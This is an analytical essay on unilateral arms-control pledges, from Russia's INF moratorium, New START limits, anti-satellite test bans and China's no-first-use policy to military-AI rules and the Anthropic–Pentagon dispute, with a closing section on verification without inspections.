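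### Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, accusing Russia of violating the treaty. Russia responded the next day by pledging not to deploy such missiles in Europe or anywhere else until American ones appeared in the same region.

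Geography helps explain the condition. An intermediate-range missile in Germany can reach Moscow, but one near Moscow cannot reach Washington, so an unconditional promise would have left Russia more exposed than the United States. The condition also gave European and Asian governments a reason to refuse American missiles, because accepting them would release Russia from its promise.

In September 2019 Vladimir Putin wrote to the leaders of several dozen countries, the European Union and NATO to explain the moratorium, and said he was open to discussing verification. NATO replied that the offer was not credible because Russia had already deployed the 9M729, a missile the treaty banned. Russia maintained that the missile's range was just under 500 kilometres, and had displayed one to foreign officials that January. The moratorium kept this class of weapons out of Europe only if Russia was right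 about the range. Otherwise, it let Russia keep missiles in the field while asking NATO to have none.

Moscow revised the offer in October 2020, saying that it had not deployed the disputed type of missile in European Russia and was ready for mutual inspections. This did not fully answer NATO's objections, because it left out Asian Russia, from which mobile launchers could move west. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich writes that the United States showed no interest in discussing the moratorium until early 2022.

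On 4 August 2025, Russia ended its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. The foreign ministry complained that it had "directly called upon NATO countries to declare a reciprocal moratorium", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025). It argued that the conditions for restraint had disappeared because events were "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. The ministry cited American plans to station two missile systems in Germany from 2026, according to Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025).

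In 2019 Russia promised to wait until American missiles were deployed, but it stopped waiting before that happened in Europe. Its case was stronger in Asia, where the United States had already deployed such weapons temporarily. The original wording did not say whether temporary deployments counted, so Russia could decide for itself when its condition had been met. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, also gave a reason that had little to do with the condition. According to Komersant Ukrainian's *The Russian Foreign Ministry explains why Russia lifted the moratorium*, he said Moscow had to use such methods "to cool down overheated heads in some NATO capitals".

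Stefanovich thinks the moratorium somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, because Russia made no deployments "of any meaningful scale" between 2019 and the middle of 2025. NATO's charge about the 9M729 directly contradicts that claim about deployments. He also acknowledges that Russia may have held back because it lacked the technology and factories to build many such missiles.

The record of the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, fits that explanation fairly well. Russia first fired one at Ukraine in November 2024 and deployed the system in Belarus in December 2025, less than five months after lifting the moratorium. The moratorium can hardly have delayed deployment before the missile was ready, so at most it did so for some of the 13 months between the first launch and the arrival in Belarus. Russia may have needed much of that time for production anyway.

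Interest in limiting these missiles has continued since the pledge ended. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that European governments were discussing whether to reopen talks with Russia on restricting some missile deployments, according to a Russian state broadcaster report, *Песков заявил о необходимости срочного диалога России и США по вооружениям* (Timoshinov, 2026).

### Keeping New START's limits without New START

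The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed each side to inspect the other's bases. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. Russia said it would still observe the limits, but American inspectors could no longer check whether it did.

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, provided the United States acted "in a similar spirit" (Liang 2025, *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* describes the offer as "without verification". Two weeks after the offer, President Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied.

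Hours after the treaty expired, Trump called it "badly negotiated" and asked for a new one. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told diplomats in Geneva that the old limits ignored Russia's larger stock of tactical nuclear weapons, which he called an "intolerable disadvantage", and did nothing about the rapid growth of China's arsenal. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, adds that China refused to join disarmament talks at this stage but urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer. DiNanno objected to the terms, so inspections alone would probably not have won American agreement. Reagan's refusal of Gorbachev's test moratorium in December 1985 was similar.

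It is less clear what the two countries did next. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was keeping to the limits and would do so "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The Kremlin confirmed press reports of talks in Abu Dhabi about an informal six-month understanding. But when the American official Christopher Yeaw was asked on 17 February whether the two sides were quietly observing the limits, he answered, "I know of no such agreement", according to RFE/RL.

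Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. Even if correct, the report does not show that the United States exceeded the limits. In May 2023, after Russia had stopped exchanging data, the United States published a count of 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024). If those numbers had changed little by 2026, it could have added 38 missiles and 131 warheads and stayed within both caps. Larger increases were still undecided. The head of US Strategic Command described putting several warheads on each land-based missile as a choice for the president, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*.

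Stefanovich judged in March 2026 that both countries seemed to be "somewhat informally observing" the limits. Russian officials sounded more pessimistic as the year went on. In July Ryabkov accused Washington of choosing an arms race after refusing to observe the limits voluntarily, the Moscow newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Рябков* (2026). Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks, but by 20 October it had received no answer to its proposals, Vedomosti reported. On 11 November Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization expressed regret that the initiative "was not implemented", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026). The phrase could mean that the limits had failed or only that the United States never agreed to them.

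Trump, Putin and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen eight days later. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Lavrov's February statement therefore remained the clearest public commitment from either side. The year that Putin offered was due to end in February 2027.

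Neither the United States nor Russia can count the other's warheads precisely without inspections. Satellites can see silos, bombers and submarines in port, but not how many warheads each missile carries. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to New START's warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it "by a small number" at times, but it had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. American intelligence could therefore rule out a rapid build-up, but not a few dozen extra warheads. Russia has a similar problem with American submarines. The US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines to comply with the treaty, and even before it expired, Russian officials had worried about whether they could confirm that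 the tubes stayed sealed, according to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

Independent estimates of deployed warheads cannot be compared directly with New START's limit of 1,550. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February 2026. That total is above the limit but is not evidence of a breach, because New START counted each bomber as carrying one warhead and left out tactical weapons. Once a treaty's counting rules have lapsed, two governments could both claim to respect "the limits" and mean different totals.

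Russia's promise may have mattered. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that Russia could load more warheads onto its existing missiles faster than the United States could. If she was right, Russia had an advantage that it apparently did not use on a large scale in the two years after it suspended the treaty. But it also had a strong interest in not provoking the United States, which keeps a large reserve of warheads in storage.

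The United States made no such pledge, so its behavior offers a rough comparison. If Stefanovich is right, the government that had pledged to respect the limits and the one that had declined behaved in much the same way in the first weeks after the expiry. Adding warheads takes time and money, so both gave up little by holding back early. A fairer test of the pledge would come later, once one side was ready to expand.

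### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. These fly straight to their target without going into orbit, and a hit leaves debris that can damage other spacecraft for years. Russia had destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile five months earlier.

Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France joined the United States by the end of 2022 in pledging not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, and the rest of the European Union followed in 2023. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for resolution 77/41, which called on all states to make the same pledge. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained. Of the four countries that have destroyed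 a satellite with such a missile, only the United States has made the pledge.

Russia and China objected that the pledge was too narrow. It bans one kind of test but leaves the United States free to keep the missile and to develop other space weapons. They prefer a treaty that would ban weapons in orbit. In September 2026, US Air Force secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had enough orbital weapons to protect its troops, according to Sputnik's *Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Says No Dialogue With US on Strategic Stability* (2026), and Ryabkov replied that Washington had not notified Russia of any such deployment. Meink's statement was consistent with the pledge, which does not mention orbital weapons.

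Tong Zhao blames the pledge's sponsor as much as its content. He thinks Moscow and Beijing now oppose a sensible measure more strongly if Washington proposes it than if a third party does, and he suggests that the United States let countries in the Global South lead. This could help governments that want to agree without appearing to give in, but it would not address the complaint that the pledge covers too little.

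Sarah Erickson, another contributor to the same annex, sees the pledge becoming a shared rule. In 2025 Italy proposed considering it in a legally binding form, and 54 companies from 17 countries have endorsed it, citing the danger of debris and the possible cost to business. But she points out that supporters have secured only one General Assembly resolution. The United States and Russia each promote a form of restraint that suits them and reject the other's. Russia has brought its own pledge, not to be the first to place weapons in outer space, before the Assembly every year since 2014, and two more states joined it in 2025. The United States opposes that pledge, partly because it is hard to tell whether a satellite is a weapon.

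The pledge probably had little effect on what the United States did. The country had last destroyed a satellite in 2008, already knew that its missile worked, and depends more than any rival on satellites that debris could hit. Most of the states that later made the same pledge had never had such a weapon. The pledge may still make a future American test less likely, since anyone tracking debris would see the breach and more than 150 governments have voted for the rule. So far, none of the other countries that have carried out these tests has joined the pledge.

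### Nuclear tests in South Asia

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and each then declared a moratorium. No treaty forbids them to test, but neither has done so since, even during repeated military crises and while expanding and modernising its arsenal. Rabia Akhtar, who discusses the two countries in the annex, concludes that unilateral steps can be useful even if they don't lead to negotiations, because they can gain time and create what she calls "pockets of predictability".

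India and Pakistan made parallel promises not to test nuclear weapons, so their cases provide little evidence about restraint that a rival does not match. Each country also knows that foreign seismic stations would easily detect a test, and that testing would free the other to resume. Both had reasons to stop in 1998 even without a promise, because they had just gathered data from several explosions and wanted relief from foreign sanctions. It is harder to explain why neither has tested in the more than 25 years since. Fear of setting off a new round of tests is probably enough to explain it, but the public declarations may help by making clear which side would be to blame.

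### China's no-first-use pledge

On 16 October 1964, the day of its first nuclear test, China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated this pledge ever since, and in July 2024 its foreign ministry published an initiative inviting the other nuclear powers to adopt the same rule. None of its main rivals has done so, but China's pledge, unlike Russia's pledges on missiles, does not depend on what other states do.

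The strongest argument for believing China's no-first-use pledge has long been the limited size and readiness of its nuclear forces. For decades China had no more than a few hundred warheads, and outside experts believed it stored most of them apart from their missiles. A country that planned to strike first would have wanted more weapons and a quicker way to launch them. Warsaw Pact war plans provided no similar evidence for Brezhnev's 1982 pledge.

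But the same forces can explain the restraint without the pledge. If China had attacked the United States or the Soviet Union first, it would have risked retaliation with thousands of warheads. A weak nuclear power therefore had nothing to gain from first use and gave up little by pledging to avoid it. The policy may have kept China's arsenal small, or China may have adopted the policy because its arsenal was already small, and for most of the period the outcome would have looked the same either way.

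Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, estimates that China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The Pentagon expects China could have 1,000 by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *Bloomberg*. China says the two larger powers must make substantial cuts before it accepts limits on its own arsenal.

A larger arsenal is compatible with no first use, because China may want to ensure that enough weapons would survive an attack. But a larger arsenal would also give a future leader options that earlier ones lacked, the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. China has also been building early-warning systems, which could let it launch while an enemy's missiles were still in the air. Launching after a real attack had begun would arguably respect the pledge, but launching after a false alarm would break it, whatever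 the leadership intended.

Zhao argues that Washington should stop dismissing the Chinese initiative and ask Beijing the questions on which the initiative's credibility depends. These include how a no-first-use rule would prohibit threats to use nuclear weapons first, and how it would distinguish between using a weapon, testing one and firing a demonstration shot during a crisis. He also thinks China should address American allies' worries about a matching American pledge.

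Clear answers to the first two questions would make parts of the pledge testable before a nuclear war. Suppose China agreed that the rule forbids nuclear threats against a country that has not used nuclear weapons. If a Chinese leader then made such a threat in a crisis over Taiwan, everyone would see the breach. If China also accepted that exploding a warhead over empty sea counts as first use, it could not later call such a shot a test. A Chinese definition cannot settle the question about allies, which concerns how others would behave under a mutual pledge.

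Routine military practice could provide further evidence. Christopher Park, writing in the annex about biological weapons, proposes that governments share their doctrine and training, because an army cannot use a weapon effectively on a large scale without training its soldiers for it. The argument is weaker for nuclear weapons, since a few officers can carry out a launch order, and crews that train to retaliate learn most of what they would need to strike first. Exercises could still provide evidence if they regularly began with a Chinese nuclear attack.

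China has so far preferred to reveal little about its nuclear forces, but that can change. It has resisted a formal agreement with the United States to give notice of missile launches, yet it now gives notice case by case, which Zhao attributes to years of promotion by other countries. The precedent is modest because American sensors would detect a launch within minutes anyway, whereas answering questions about first use would limit what China could threaten in a war over Taiwan.

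## Pledges on military AI by governments and their suppliers

Pledges about military AI, unlike those on missiles or nuclear tests, mostly concern how a person and software share a decision, which satellites cannot observe. Armed forces also buy much of this software from private companies, so a supplier can make its own pledge and try to hold its customer to it.

### What the American directive requires

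The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon order that dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the directive does not ban such weapons, despite many news reports to the contrary. Senior officials have said that the United States may have to develop them if its competitors do.

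The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government explained in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander may exercise judgment simply by deciding when, where and why to release the weapon, without anyone approving each target.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden or mass attack, provided they target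 equipment and not people. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

Whether a weapon needs senior review depends largely on whether it counts as autonomous. If an operator sends a munition against a particular formation of tanks, the munition is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target is not a "specific target group". Software that proposes targets for a person to approve is also semi-autonomous, however quickly the person approves them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, proposes updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure.

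The directive is therefore mostly a promise about procedure, and outsiders learn little about how the procedure works. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress learns more, because the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These duties make a domestic audience more likely to discover a breach, but a foreign rival learns from them only what Congress makes public.

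### From one state's text to 58 endorsements

In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy at a conference in The Hague. Much of the US-drafted text resembled the Pentagon's own rules, including its provisions on legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. After consulting other governments, the United States issued a revised version that November and invited them to endorse it. By November 2024, 58 states had done so, according to the Congressional Research Service, but China and Russia had not.

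The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. As with the American pledge on anti-satellite tests, other states joined, but not those whose restraint would matter most to Washington. Many of the states that joined were American allies, which gave up little by endorsing it. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still citing the number of endorsing states from November 2024, so the list may have stopped growing.

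The first version also said that states should keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the revised version did not. The United States, Britain and France had already jointly promised this in July 2022, in a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would maintain human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar statement.

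China partly did so six months later, when President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a rare case of a rival matching a declaration on military AI, but the Lima wording is narrower. It omits the three Western powers' promise of human involvement in "informing" the decision. If software that filters radar data produced a false warning of incoming missiles, a human would still decide whether to respond with nuclear weapons, as Lima requires, but perhaps without that involvement. Russia has joined neither statement, and neither includes a way to verify compliance. No leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so both statements are weak evidence of willingness to give anything up.

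### The summits

The conference in The Hague was the first of three on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have produced increasingly detailed non-binding texts.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

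The organisers did not invite Russia to the first summit, and Israel attended but did not sign. China signed the first text, which was very general, but declined the more specific Seoul blueprint, which included the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted narrower nuclear wording in Lima, so China's objection in Seoul may have been to the rest of the blueprint, to the forum, or to the word "informing" in the nuclear sentence.

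The American refusal in 2026 was a bigger change, because the United States had done more than any other country to promote such texts. At A Coruña the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead. A prisoner's dilemma would not explain the refusal if Washington simply preferred no such limits, as in the disarmament talks of 1955.

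### What the Trump administration has kept, changed and dropped

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide to American policy.

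Trump's instructions for the update call for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but do not repeat the phrase about human judgment. The two requirements differ, because a weapon that picks its own targets within an area set by a general still respects the chain of command. But the memorandum also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and it keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from an American privacy organisation, dismisses the language on rights as lip service.

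The memorandum also rescinds Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI and its "associated guidance", which included a framework that forbade agencies to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that may. Congress separately stated in the defence authorisation act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The explicit prohibition therefore appears to be gone, while the statement of policy remains in law. The change shows how easily one administration can withdraw another's promise, though it is not evidence that anyone plans to automate a launch.

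Other documents point towards more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without releasing it. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and says that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future systems. But the practice the official described is stricter than anything Directive 3000.09 requires, so the Pentagon could abandon it without breaking its own rule.

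On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing the command. In November 2025 the United States voted against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one the year before.

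### What China says and does

In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting of experts that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates with no human control at any stage, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, then any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five, so banning only those weapons would barely restrict any country, including China.

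China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and the army has made preparing for it a central aim. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included new uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles. Observers could see that China had built the vehicles, or at least models of them, but not how much control their operators would have. China has not published a weapons-review rule comparable to Directive 3000.09. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", without giving evidence. Chinese officials could reply that the American directive permits the weapons it regulates. Both governments have kept their options open, and each can cite the other's wording as a reason.

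### Google's weapons exclusion

Companies have sometimes promised more than their governments. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon analyse drone video under Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest the following spring, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. It promised not to pursue certain applications, including weapons, meaning technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so, and surveillance that violated international norms.

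The exclusion allowed much military work, since Google said from the start that it would continue to cooperate with armed forces on cybersecurity and training, among other things. In October 2018 it withdrew from bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, but in 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion successor contract. General computing services can support almost any operation, so outsiders could not easily tell whether Google was keeping its promise.

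In February 2025 Google removed the weapons exclusion from its AI principles. Its executives wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The 2018 pledge had not been conditional on what competitors did. The employees who had pushed Google into making the pledge also had less influence by then. In 2024 the company had dismissed about 50 workers after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. By December 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini model to its staff on a new internal platform.

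Maven continued through substitution, in which a customer replaces a supplier that refuses. After Google left, Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over much of the work and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. The company accepted most military uses but wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused.

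Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for weapons without human oversight, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He also thought the law had not anticipated that AI could assemble scattered but legally available data into a picture of any person's life. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance, which was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement. It objected to letting a company decide which lawful operations could go ahead.

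The two sides thus disagreed less about current plans than about who should control future ones. If the Pentagon never intended to use Claude in these ways, accepting the limits would have changed little in practice. Its refusal suggests that it valued keeping the option, the principle of control, or both. The government's worry about control was reasonable, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know that its maker will not object in the middle of an operation.

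Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Such designations are meant to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. Anthropic challenged both designations in separate courts, which reached different results.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the designation under the narrower law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a military system. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her permanent injunction also covers related measures against the company, but it leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*,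 considers this distinction central to the ruling.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind the designation, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers interference by "any person", and the majority held that a supplier can be a risk without a hostile motive. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

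The majority also found that the order was issued because Anthropic rejected a contract term and was unconnected to the company's public advocacy on AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. That finding is hard to reconcile with the California ruling on the same facts. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the company's government model after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory issue updates.

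One designation is now blocked, but contractors are still subject to the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises those on defence programmes to treat the exclusion as an active requirement. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely.

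The refusal was expensive, which makes Anthropic's two limits more credible than when it had merely stated them. The company claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of Reuters and Al Jazeera reports. No court has tested that figure. But Claude went to the top of Apple's American download chart in the days after the break, and in November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing. A supplier with many other customers can afford a refusal that would ruin a company that sold only to the military, so the refusal was a costly signal, but perhaps less costly than the claimed losses imply.

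### Whether a refusal changes anything

In February, xAI reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its model on classified systems for any lawful purpose, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. One argument is that if the military can replace a supplier this quickly, refusing only changes who gets paid. Refusing may even do harm if the replacement is less careful or its model is less reliable, much as a developer's restraint can help a more dangerous rival win a race.

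One company's refusal rarely blocks a military use of AI when other companies can supply it. Suppose four companies can do the job and one refuses. If each of the other three independently has a 50% chance of refusing, the first refusal blocks the use only about 12% of the time, when all three also refuse. If the first company's example raises each of their chances to 70%, this happens about 34% of the time. A refusal therefore matters more when it influences other suppliers, but the customer still usually finds a willing supplier.

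Suppliers are not fully interchangeable and their terms can change, which this calculation leaves out. Replacing a model that is already built into classified systems takes time. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and the department later set a deadline of 30 September to end all work involving Anthropic. In the meantime, military users had to test and learn another product, so the delay was a real burden on the customer, though a modest achievement for a pledge.

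The better argument for refusal is that other companies then have to justify their own terms. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said publicly that it shared Anthropic's two red lines, and it added a third on automated high-stakes decisions. After criticism, it amended the agreement within days to say more about surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original announcement had looked opportunistic. Without the comparison to Anthropic, OpenAI might have explained itself much less.

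The published wording on weapons was weaker than a ban. OpenAI's model may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Department's Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment rather than human control, so the clause may exclude very little. OpenAI said the contract referred to the law and policy in force when it was signed, so a later, looser directive would not weaken it, but the 2023 standard this preserves is itself flexible. OpenAI also said that it would keep control of its safety systems and run the model only in the cloud, which might restrict weapons use more than the clause does.

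Those technical controls are more likely to work than contractual limits, but the government is less willing to accept them. A company can seldom see what users do on a classified network, so it may never learn that they have broken a contractual limit. A model trained to refuse certain tasks needs no monitoring, but the appeals court counted Claude's refusals as evidence that it was a risk. In his June memorandum, Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, prevent its use or materially modify it without government approval.

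The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The wording does not quite support this, since a company can object to a use without being able to prevent it. But suppliers will probably interpret it the same way, and some may drop limits they would otherwise have proposed.

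The government responded to Anthropic's terms partly by making it riskier for other companies to propose their own. The dispute also brought the matter to legislators, whose rules would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in mid-2026 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Meanwhile, agencies are under orders to make it faster to adopt advanced models from several vendors. If agencies can switch vendors more easily, one company's refusal will affect them less.

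## What can be verified when nobody has agreed to inspect

Outsiders can learn little about how an army uses AI software on a classified network, but many other pledges concern things they can see. Rivals can monitor these with national technical means, such as satellites and seismic stations. Independent scientists and companies can also collect evidence, sometimes with the pledger's permission. The pledger can offer its own proof, even if no rival has asked for it.

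### What a rival can see for itself

Between the world wars, the great powers signed naval treaties in Washington and London that limited large warships but provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one soon enough. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, contrast these treaties with the failure to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Rivals could have used the same spies and newspapers to check a unilateral pledge, so a pledge about battleships would have been easier to believe than one about aircraft or armies.

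Satellites later made missile silos hard to hide. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the SALT I agreement possible, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Mobile missiles could still evade the satellites of the time by moving at night, so the INF Treaty needed inspectors.

Rivals also draw on what they know of the pledger's habits and motives, and when they lack access, they can rely on the pledger having no motive to cheat. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, consider it certain that the United States took nuclear weapons off its surface ships after 1991, because American military planning and purchasing are open enough for anyone to check. They are less sure about Russia, which reveals less. But they are confident that Russia no longer makes highly enriched uranium for weapons, although the plants that once did so still run, because its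 large stock gives it no motive to make more.

### The seismic stations of 1986

Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium was in its tenth month when an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), proposed placing seismic stations near each superpower's main test site. The Soviet Academy of Sciences obtained its government's approval within a week. According to the Los Angeles Times (1986), a Soviet scientist said the aim was to convince sceptics that a test ban could be verified. By the end of August, American and Soviet seismologists were running three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987), who organised the project, describes how they worked.

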